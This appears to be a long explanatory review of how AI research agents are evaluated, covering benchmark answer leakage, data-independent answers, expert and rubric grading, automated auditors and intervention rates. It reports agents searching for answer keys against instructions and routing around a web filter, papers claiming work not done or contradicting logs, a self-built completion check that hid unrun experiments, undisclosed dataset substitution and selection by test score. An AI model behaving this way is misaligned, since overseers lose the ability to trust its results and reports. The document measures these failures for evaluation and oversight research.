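A small example shows how the range can be so wide. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if researchers exclude the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its 50% horizon is therefore shorter than 20 hours in the first case, about 20 hours in the second, and longer in the third. The estimate can move this much when a benchmark has few long tasks, because there is little other data to constrain it.

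METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and two of its three estimates are far above that. The lowest is within the measurable range, but it is not necessarily correct. A user who needs the work done should count a cheated run as a failure. It is harder to decide how to count that run when measuring what the model is capable of, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly.

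### Agents that looked up the published answer

An agent with web access may simply find the answer key. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this raised scores on SciConBench, the paper's benchmark of more than 9,000 medical questions. Each question comes from a Cochrane review, in which experts assess the studies on a clinical question and write a conclusion. The agent has to find the evidence on the web and write its own conclusion, and the experts' conclusion is the answer key.

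Language models grade an answer by splitting the agent's and the experts' conclusions into single facts. Precision is high if the published review supports the agent's facts and does not contradict them. Recall is the share of the experts' facts that the agent's conclusion covers. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, so an agent needs high precision and high recall to score well. The experts' conclusions score 0.95 under this procedure.

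The main test used 268 questions from reviews that appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the answers. But the agents searched for the reviews on the web, despite instructions not to. Jung writes in a blog post that the team noticed this while reading the agents' logs.

The researchers then put a filter between the agents and the web. It blocked Cochrane's pages, search results that matched a review's title, results published after the review, and any web page that mentioned Cochrane. All eight systems' scores fell, by between 0.020 and 0.172. The score of OpenAI's o3-deep-research, the best of them, fell from 0.508 to 0.337. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.382 to 0.297, hardly better than the 0.291 it scored without web access.

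The filter may have blocked some legitimate evidence, since many medical papers mention Cochrane, but this probably explains only a small part of the loss. The team checked 150 search results and pages, half of them blocked, and found that on average 93% of the blocked material would have leaked the answer. The filter also missed some indirect leaks, such as news reports about a review, so even the filtered scores may be slightly too high.

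Leakage raised the scores, but even when agents could access the reviews, the best one scored little more than half as much as the experts' text. Newer models do better, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 with the filter on. All these scores depend on difficult judgements about whether a review supports a fact. Two doctors agreed on 69% of such judgements, and the grading model agreed with the doctors about as often. The grader also marks down true statements that are not in the review, so it would penalise an agent for discovering something the experts had missed.

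### Correct answers that do not depend on the data

Many benchmarks for "AI scientists" give an agent a dataset and a question and grade the answer against a key. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked whether a correct answer shows that the agent used the dataset. In one of their runs, an agent had to say which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line the blood vessels. The researchers had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing, answered PECAM1 anyway, and got full credit.

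An agent can give that answer from memory, because PECAM1 is a well-known marker of these cells. Reading the run does not show whether the answer depends on the data, because two agents can take the same steps on the original data even if only one of them would change its answer on different data. Researchers have to change the data and run the agents again to tell them apart.

Zhang and Li did this for 18 questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built on published studies of gene activity in individual cells. For each question they chose a statistic that determines the answer, such as how much more active a gene is in one cell type than in the others. They then made three new versions of the data:

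- A neutral version shuffles the rows and renames the samples, so the right answer stays the same.
- A withdrawn version removes the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting the gene.
- A reversed version makes the data support a different option. In the PECAM1 task, the researchers swapped its values with those of PAX7, a muscle gene.

The researchers recalculated the statistic on every version to confirm that each edit had worked. The agents ran without web access. They changed their answers on the neutral versions no more often than when they repeated a run, so the changes on the other versions were not just noise.

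For ten questions about genes, the researchers also replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, which left the evidence intact but made answering from memory much harder. The table shows the credit three Claude models earned under the original answer key. In the last two rows, the data no longer support that key, so agents that followed the data would have earned little credit.

| What the agents received | All 18 questions | Ten gene questions, real names | Ten gene questions, coded names |
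|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| No data | 83% | 87% | 27% |
| Evidence withdrawn | 77% | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence reversed | 30% | 36% | 4% |

Having the data raised the score by only 12 points, from 83% to 95%. When names were coded, the agents had little but the data to go on, and they still earned 91%. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs with coded names, compared with 58% when they could see the names. This suggests that the agents could analyse the data, but that prior knowledge often overrode the evidence.

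Zhang and Li propose a stricter measure, evidence-grounded accuracy. An answer earns credit only if the agent is correct on the original data, changes its answer or says the data are insufficient when the evidence is removed, and switches to the newly supported option when the evidence is reversed. The Claude models scored 41%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of the six agents tested, scored highest on this measure, although with so few agents the change in ranking could be chance.

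The 41% probably understates how often the agents used the data. On a multiple-choice question, an agent can measure the three remaining genes, find that none fits, and correctly infer the missing one. This uses the data but earns no credit, because the answer did not change. About a fifth of the correct runs fit this pattern. The agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs, which may be a fairer estimate for questions of this type. That test is also imperfect, because a scientist who saw a muscle gene active in blood vessels might reasonably suspect a labelling mistake. But most runs that kept the old answer did not mention any conflict. All these percentages are imprecise because there were only 18 questions.

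The study also found wrong answer keys. It started with 22 questions that a single statistic could decide, and the original data did not support the benchmark's answer to four of them. One of those four answers named a gene that was absent from the files.

On four problems from a second benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, the grader had the opposite fault, and its scores hid the agent's use of the data. Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a difference between patients and controls as 1.87, when the true value was 2.40. After the researchers swapped the two groups, it answered −1.87, as an agent that relied on the data should. Both answers were outside the permitted margin, so they scored zero, the same as a guess.

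Zhang and Li recommend that benchmarks supply two further versions of every question, one with the data withdrawn and one with the evidence reversed, report the score without data, and let agents answer that the data are insufficient. When they added that answer option, credit on the withdrawn versions fell from 77% to 31%, and accuracy on the original data did not fall. The option helped much less with reversed evidence, where the data do support an answer.

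They also tested a language model that graded whole runs against the original key. In about 12% of comparisons on the reversed versions, it scored a run that followed the data higher than one that ignored the data. When it was told that matching the key was not enough, the share rose to 82%.

### What a repair removes

Kirgis and colleagues accept in principle that researchers should use audits to fix benchmark tasks and then trust the scores. They doubt that this works in practice, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut that a capable agent will find.

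The reply is strongest for wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and impossible requests. These faults do not depend on the agent, so each needs only one good correction, as the repaired airline tasks show. Finding them all is harder. BIRD, a benchmark for translating questions into database queries, had two independent annotators and an expert review, yet *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports widespread errors in a subset of it. Corrections also have to reach the benchmark's users. Cuadron and colleagues found that τ²-bench had inherited the uncorrected airline tasks.

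An audit can also report a fault that is not in the benchmark. *Veritas* ran the reference solutions for 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, and 22 of them failed the tasks' tests. It attributed the failures to its own set-up and excluded those 22 tasks.

Deleting faulty tasks is quicker than repairing them but leaves less evidence about how reliable the agent is. For an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks, going from 50 tasks to 26 increases the standard error from 5.7 to 7.8 percentage points. If complicated tasks are more likely to contain mistakes, the remaining tasks will also be easier than the work they are meant to represent.

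Agents tend to find new shortcuts after old ones are blocked. After Jung and colleagues built their filter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled the identifier of a published review and used it to fetch the text from a different database. The team blocked this route too, and describes its filter as a set of rules that must keep changing. Prior knowledge is even harder to guard against. Zhang and Li's 18 questions had correct answer keys, but agents could still answer most of the questions without data. This problem is likely to grow even if benchmark designers make no new mistakes, because future models will probably be able to recall more of the published literature.

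A sound grader may also miss differences in how agents behave. On 13 of the airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Correcting the answer keys would not have revealed this difference.

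Part of Zhang and Li's test could also work in open-ended research, where there is no answer key to repair. An evaluator can remove the evidence cited for a conclusion and check whether the agent still reaches it, even if nobody knows whether the conclusion is true. This would expose conclusions that do not depend on their cited evidence, but not other integrity defects in papers written by agents, such as leaving out failed experiments.

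## Expert grading of open-ended research by agents

A question that nobody has answered has no answer key, so someone has to judge the work itself, including whether the agent did what its paper describes.

Some developers have used conference peer review to test their systems. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that reviewers accepted three of four papers that a system called Carl produced with varying amounts of human help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues consider peer review a weak test. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice given the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances, which amounts to reporting pass@k. If each paper had a 20% chance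 of acceptance, at least one of ten would be accepted 89% of the time.

Researchers have tried three alternatives. In the first, researchers who have written an unpublished paper grade an agent's attempt at the same question. In the second, scientists write acceptance conditions before the agent starts. In the third, investigators inspect the code and logs behind a finished paper.

### Authors who grade an attempt at their own question

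Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a finished paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's work as a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One is about how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other is about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables, such as TabPFN, receives data unlike its training data. The factory would need such a detector if it bought machines from a new supplier.

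Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, a scaffold that accepts models from different companies. Each run had $3,000 for model calls, additional GPU credit, and access to the open web. The agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers fixed a software bug during the runs, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for a more readable rewrite at the end.

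The agents completed all the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The authors of the original papers nevertheless rejected both results:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
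| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The TabPFN agent tested a handful of signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The personas agent's reviewers found one of its results potentially interesting. Training a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not.

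### Where the two projects went wrong

The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' early approaches, but the agents dropped them after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to poor judgement about what a publishable result requires and a failure to backtrack.

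The agents' AI reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the authors raised later, such as that six failed statistics do not establish that nothing would work. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The authors describe this as a lack of creative problem solving, though some of them see a failure of logic or an inability to let go of early conclusions.

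The agents also managed their resources badly and drifted from their instructions. Both left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and knew that their papers were below the required standard. Only one used the paid review available to each. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

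The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result more attractive. Subagents, which handled parts of the work, invented or misreported results five times. The coordinating agent had instructions to check their work and caught all five.

### How much two rejections prove

Two rejections are weak evidence about a success rate. An agent whose papers deserved acceptance half the time would still have both rejected in a quarter of such studies. Before seeing any results, the team's collaborators gave a median probability of 30% for a weak accept or better. If each paper had that chance, both would be rejected about half the time. The low scores and the similar failures in the logs are more informative, because neither paper came close to acceptance.

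Bias probably didn't decide the outcome, although the graders knew that an agent had written the papers and might have preferred their own solutions. Both found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and objected mainly to the data, the reasoning and the writing. The AI reviewer, which had no solution of its own, made many of the same criticisms. Its overall verdicts are weaker support because it rejected every draft it saw. The sample contained no acceptable paper, so we can't calculate how often it rejects good ones.

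The experiment compares the agents with the standard of a leading conference, not with a person working under the same limits. It would help to know what a skilled person could do in six days, since the original authors took much longer. In a stronger test, outside experts would also grade the agents' papers with a paper by human researchers hidden among them.

The scaffold may have caused some of the failures. The software bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run. The agent lost part of its working context at each restart, which could have made it forget instructions. The team considers this unimportant because both runs failed in similar ways. A rerun of the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold is better evidence, because that set-up did not have the bug.

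The rerun reproduced most of the same failures, including experiments too small to support a conclusion and a paper without a new contribution. GPT-5.6 Sol mismanaged its resources in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. However, it found and used a dataset with a real change in distribution, whereas Claude had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. The team reports its own analysis and AI reviews for this run instead of a score from the original authors, so the run is better treated as support for the diagnosis than as a third rejection.

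The set-up also required the agent to write a paper and gave it no way to report that it had failed to answer the question. This may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to present its failed attempts as a negative finding. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team publicly doubt that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human researchers, and that this could have influenced how they designed the study and read the logs. They have released the reviews and survey responses, but withheld the agent's TabPFN paper and detailed logs because the original paper was not yet public. Outsiders can therefore fully check only the personas run.

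### Conditions written before the research begins

An author's review takes days, and the author's standards may shift after seeing the result. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had scientists set their grading conditions before seeing the results. Ten scientists, most with current or former posts at US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. About half of the follow-ups are exploratory and have no single number to improve. One of these asks how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails.

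For each problem, Claude Opus 5 turned the scientist's proposal into a task description and two lists of conditions, which the scientists then edited. One list, on integrity, covers faults that would make a paper untrustworthy whatever its findings, such as numbers that do not match the logs. The other covers the required files and the scientific standard the follow-up has to meet. The agents could read all these requirements before they started.

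Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. The agents had the original paper with its code and data, internet access, and computers chosen in consultation with the scientists. They had no time limit, and the software relaunched an agent up to five times if it stopped before finishing.

None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity list. The 21 papers that passed it came from three agents: 11 from GPT-6 Astra, six from GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5. A single failed condition was enough to fail a paper, and many papers had several kinds of defect:

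| Integrity defect | Papers out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| Paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| Agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for existing methods | 15 |
| Numbers written into the code and presented as computed | 2 |

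Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers as not honest, but the conditions do not measure intent, and a mismatch between a paper and its code can be an oversight. The failure rate would still be high under a less strict rule. If a paper had to meet only 90% of the integrity conditions to pass, 31 would pass and 104 would still fail.

The strict rule matters more for the finding that no paper met the full standard. If a paper had an independent 84% chance of meeting each of 30 conditions, it would meet all 30 only about once in 200 attempts. GPT-6 Astra's papers met 84% of the conditions on files and scientific standards, and four of its 15 papers met at least 90% of those on scientific success. Whether a paper that meets most of the conditions should count as a failure depends on whether each condition is really necessary, as the scientists said.

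The reasons for failure also varied in seriousness. Missing or inadequate files affected 128 papers. Some of the missing files, such as a plan written before the evaluation or a record of failed attempts, were needed to check the research. Eighty-three papers missed a scientific target. The other 52 failed for other reasons, and the judge recorded no missed target for them.

### The reliability of an automated judge

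GPT-6 Astra judged all 135 papers, including its own 15, which received the best scores. It graded each paper four times, and a condition counted as met only if at least three gradings agreed. In a test on 52 papers, its four overall grades were identical for 86.5% of them, compared with 57.7% when Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge. Consistent grades can still be biased, and Lee and colleagues could test for favouritism by comparing how the two judges rank the agents.

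They did compare the judge with the scientists, who read three anonymous papers each and wrote down their criticisms. The table counts all criticisms together:

| What the scientists criticised | Criticisms | Covered by the conditions | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to achieve the follow-up's goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% |
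| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The perfect agreement in the first row is limited evidence of the judge's accuracy, because a comparison based on criticisms mainly tests whether the judge finds faults. A judge that failed everything would also do well, so the comparison gives little information about how often the judge rejects sound work. The scientists read papers rather than auditing logs, so their answers do not directly confirm the 114 integrity failures. To confirm those, an independent person would have to check a sample of the failures and a sample of the passes against the code.

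The lower agreement on quality and impact shows that written conditions can miss problems a scientist would notice. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had credited the same paper with substantial engagement with the literature because it included comparisons with earlier work.

Lee and colleagues' integrity results seem to conflict with those of Kirgis and colleagues, who found no significant misrepresentation by Claude Opus 4.8. All 15 papers by the same model in Lee and colleagues' study failed the integrity list, and nine claimed work that the model had not completed. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception that made results more attractive, while Lee and colleagues counted any serious mismatch. The different scaffolds may also matter, since the coordinating agent in the shadow evaluations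 was explicitly told to check its subagents' work. Two papers are too few to establish that this helped.

Lee and colleagues also read the trajectories behind 64 papers. In 58, the agent had accepted a limited check as proof that the work was complete. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script left out all four at one setting. The model then built its completion check from the launch script instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments had never run.

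In 34 of the 64 trajectories, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but did not go back to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, noted that its method did worse than the existing one when fitted to the full dataset and missed the target for learning from less data. It then wrote the paper around those results and reported them honestly, but the scientist had asked for a method that worked.

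For a given agent, papers that took longer met about the same share of conditions as those that took less time.

### Traps for automated scientists

*The More You Automate, the Less You See*, by Nihar Shah and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether automated research systems break rules in ways that the papers they write might not reveal. It examines Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, which both carry a project from an idea to a finished paper. The researchers invented a task in which a hidden rule determines whether a sequence of coloured shapes is accepted or rejected. Because the task was new, the language models could not have learned its answers from the internet.

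To catch data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a system that had learned the rule perfectly should score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test data. Each system completed 20 runs.

Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the data they were supposed to use. AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs and 97.5% in a fourth, and its code showed that it had evaluated its models on a subset or on data it had generated itself. It did the same in a fifth run, where it scored 80.3% against a limit of 80%. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one run and scored 71% against a limit of 70%. In another, it generated its own data and scored 66%, below the same limit. Neither of Agent Laboratory's papers disclosed the substitution, and AI Scientist v2 sometimes failed to disclose it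 too. Impossible scores therefore revealed some of the substitutions, but not those that produced ordinary scores.

To test for misuse of metrics, the researchers defined two equally suitable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. They then added wrong labels that lowered one measure more than the other, so a system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher one.

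The measures Agent Laboratory reported depended mainly on their order in the instructions. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when the colour measure would have looked better. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. In three of ten runs under one condition, it reported only the more flattering measure, but so few cases could be due to chance. AI Scientist v2 reported neither of the requested measures in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead, such as training loss. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

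The systems also had to choose four of 20 datasets for their experiments. The researchers randomised the order of the list, yet Agent Laboratory chose the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its datasets from the easiest fifth when it could see the best previous scores and 18% when it could not. Those scores were higher for easier datasets.

### Choosing experiments by their test scores

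The clearest problem was selective reporting. Both systems run several experiments and use a language model to decide which one to develop or report. The researchers collected sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. A system that chose by validation score would make the same choice after the reversal.

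| Choice | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore used test scores to choose, which can inflate the reported result. Each percentage comes from ten repeats of 20 projects, so it is less precise than one from 200 independent trials would be, but the changes are probably too large for this imprecision to explain. The problem comes from the software's design, which shows test scores to the model that makes the choice. Developers could fix it by withholding the scores until the end.

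Both systems date from 2025, and AI Scientist v2 used o3-mini to write its code. The problem also occurs in newer agents. In Lee and colleagues' study, 23 papers used held-out data during development, including one by GPT-6 Astra.

### Reading papers and reading logs

Shah's team also tested whether an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find such flaws. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. The auditor checked each project once with only the paper and once with the paper, logs and code.

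| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | False-alarm rate with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. This makes sense because the text does not show an undisclosed subset or an omitted experiment. The comparison does not separate the effect of the logs from that of the code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) similarly describes agents as reliable checkers when they run the code.

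An accuracy of 74% is too low for an automatic verdict. With logs and code, the auditor found 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the others. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 papers had a given flaw, it would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 270. The researchers inserted some flaws by hand, including data leakage, and changed the logs to match. Like the errors planted to test monitors, these may be easier to detect than natural ones. The study did not measure how well people would do with the same material, although people had already found the undisclosed datasets by reading the code.

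Shah's team recommends that journals and conferences require logs and code for research that agents do on their own. This would make omissions easier to find if the logs are complete and the agent cannot edit them.

The developers of the two systems did not dispute the main findings. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called them "worth taking seriously", according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report by *Science*. He added that such systems already carry warnings that people must oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who worked on AI Scientist, said its developers do not recommend publishing its output as it stands. Sakana AI, the company behind AI Scientist, did not respond to Undark's request for comment.

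This reply fairly describes how the developers want people to use the systems. But a supervisor who reads only the finished paper may have no better chance of detecting misconduct than the auditor did, so oversight has to extend to code and logs. News reports have described the misconduct more strongly than the study does. NDTV writes that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected, whereas the study documents undisclosed, self-generated datasets and selection by test score. Models did run on those datasets, so the reported scores were real, but they did not measure what they were supposed to.

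### What the usual measures would have recorded

A success rate, a validation score and the time to an alarm would each have recorded only some of these failures:

| Failure | Success rate | Validation score | Time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper below conference standard | Recorded if an expert grades it | Missed | Recorded: the AI reviewer objected during the run |
| Promising ideas dropped after small tests | Recorded only as part of a rejection | Missed | Recorded if a monitor compares the work with the plan |
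| Four planned experiments never run | Missed unless the grader checks the plan | Missed | Missed by the agent's own check |
| Undisclosed change of dataset | Missed if the grader reads only the paper | Recorded only if the score is implausible | Recorded if a monitor reads the code |
| Experiment chosen by its test score | Missed, and possibly counted as a success | Recorded if the agent reports both scores | Recorded if a monitor sees how the agent chose |
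| Claim of work not done | Missed if the grader reads only the paper | Missed | Recorded if a monitor compares the draft with the logs |

Comparing validation and test scores would help reveal selective reporting, because an experiment chosen for its test score may have a much lower validation score. AI Scientist v2 reported only a test score in all 20 runs of the leakage experiment, and Agent Laboratory reported a validation score in 12 of its 20 runs.

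Measuring the time to the first alarm would make the shadow evaluations look misleadingly good. If the personas agent made its decisive error when it settled on a method after five hours, which nobody has tested by rerunning it from that point, the authors' verdict came at least 139 hours later. The AI reviewer had already rejected drafts while the agent still had time and money to start again. Counting only up to the first alarm would therefore give a much shorter delay and leave out the agent's failure to change course.

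## Records and surveys of agents in use

Benchmarks and expert reviews test agents on work that researchers have selected, while some companies and laboratories publish records of the ordinary work they give agents. These records cover many more tasks than an experiment can, but the organisation that runs the agents often decides what to count.

### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the term means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge that it had built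 such a system.

In the same report, more than half of the successful tasks from the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. This figure also comes from OpenAI itself.

The figure covers only successful tasks, so it is not a success rate. If agents attempted 100 such tasks and 70 succeeded, fewer than 35 succeeded without help, and even if all 100 succeeded, fewer than 50 did so without help. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, adds that OpenAI's success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose 60 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 20 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 75%, but the true rate could be from 60% to 80%. Uncertain outcomes are probably common in research, where it may take months to find out whether a result holds.

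The share of tasks with "at least one" intervention also rises with task length. If people intervene at a constant average rate of once per nine hours of work, they will intervene in 11% of one-hour tasks, about half of six-hour tasks and 99% of forty-hour tasks. The figure for four- to eight-hour tasks is therefore not comparable with figures for shorter or longer ones.

OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. This figure measures how long agents run, so time spent fixing the wrong problem counts as much as successful work. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but eWeek notes that the available computing power had also grown, which makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

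### Errors and caution in one number

An intervention rate depends on how often the agent goes wrong and on how readily its supervisor steps in. Suppose a cautious supervisor intervenes in 90% of tasks with an error and in 40% of tasks without one. A relaxed supervisor intervenes in 50% and 5%. Each intervention in a task with an error removes the error. For 100 tasks, the results are:

| Agent and supervisor | Tasks with an error | Tasks with an intervention | Errors left in the results |
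|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent, cautious supervisor | 20 | 50 | 2 |
| Better agent, relaxed supervisor | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Worse agent, relaxed supervisor | 40 | 23 | 20 |

The better agent has both the highest and the lowest intervention rates in the table. Someone who compared only the intervention rates in the first and last rows would choose the worse agent, even though ten times as many errors remain in its results.

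An intervention does not prove that the run would have failed. People also step in for reasons unrelated to errors, such as to grant access to a computer or to change the experiment after changing their minds about it. An agent may also be able to recover from an error without help, as happened in about a quarter of the Terminal-Bench runs with an error.

For the same reasons, a fall in the intervention rate over time is hard to interpret. The agents may have improved, or their supervisors may have come to trust them more. OpenAI says its researchers are delegating increasingly complex tasks, which could keep the rate high even as the agents get better.

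A company could separate these effects with two further measurements. It could check a random sample of the tasks in which nobody intervened, to estimate how many errors the supervisors missed. It could also copy some runs at the moment of intervention and let the copies continue without help, to see how many would have failed.

### Ten steps at a time

The main evidence on agents outside a single company is a survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 responses from people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use.

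In 68% of these systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Three quarters of the teams use no formal benchmark and depend on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which compare two versions with real users. Reliability is the developers' greatest challenge.

The ten-step limit is mostly a design decision. Developers give up some of the agent's capability for more control, so a person steps in whether or not anything has gone wrong. An intervention in OpenAI's figure could be a response to a problem, so the two numbers measure different things.

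Frequent handovers can also shorten the time taken to detect errors. If a person checks the work every ten steps, they have a chance to notice an error within ten steps, whereas failed Terminal-Bench runs continued for about 30 steps after the decisive error. The benefit depends on whether the person notices the error, which the survey did not measure.

Pan and colleagues had no affiliation with the organisations they interviewed, but they relied on what developers told them and did not inspect the systems. Their sample is also unlikely to be representative, since they found many participants through their own professional network and at events for agent developers. Projects abandoned because the agent was too unreliable would not appear among the 86 deployed systems. Even with a random sample of that size, the 68% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The team presents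 its results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

The answers also date from 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. Some teams kept old models running because switching to a new one would break their agent. A new model's higher benchmark score therefore does not guarantee that a product built around the old one will become more reliable.

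*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cites the survey as evidence of a gap between what agents can propose and what people can trust. It argues that scientists can now generate candidate discoveries faster than they can verify them.

### Nine hundred agents reviewing one another

A twelve-week experiment in 2026 tested whether agents could do some of this verification themselves. In it, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Torres (2026, *No. 036*) credits the resulting preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, to Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors. Schmidgall also co-developed Agent Laboratory, one of the systems that Shah's team had found choosing experiments by their test scores.

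The company alphaXiv ran the server and led the study, so the organisers are reporting on their own experiment. Outsiders can check the results because the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs are public. Unless another source is named, the figures below come from Maier's detailed summary of the preprint.

Human operators chose the topics and provided computers and money, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news report, says that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and that nobody had fully verified their accounts. It adds that the preprint had not been peer reviewed and that all the research was computational.

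The agents' checks gave very different results depending on what the checker used:

| Check | Material used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating headline findings | Saved output files | Every tested claim matched |
| Review of flawed drafts | Text only | Referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 |
| Review of the corrected versions | Text only | Referees repeated the objection in 10 of 16 |
| Testing major criticisms | Scripts run on the data | 77 of 156 overturned the headline conclusion |
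| Testing minor criticisms | Scripts run on the data | 24 of 120 overturned the headline conclusion |

The text-only referees objected to the corrected drafts almost as often as to the flawed ones, so an objection was weak evidence that a draft was unsound. Their objections were partly justified because the corrected drafts still had a limitation, but the referees failed to distinguish authors who disclosed it from authors who did not.

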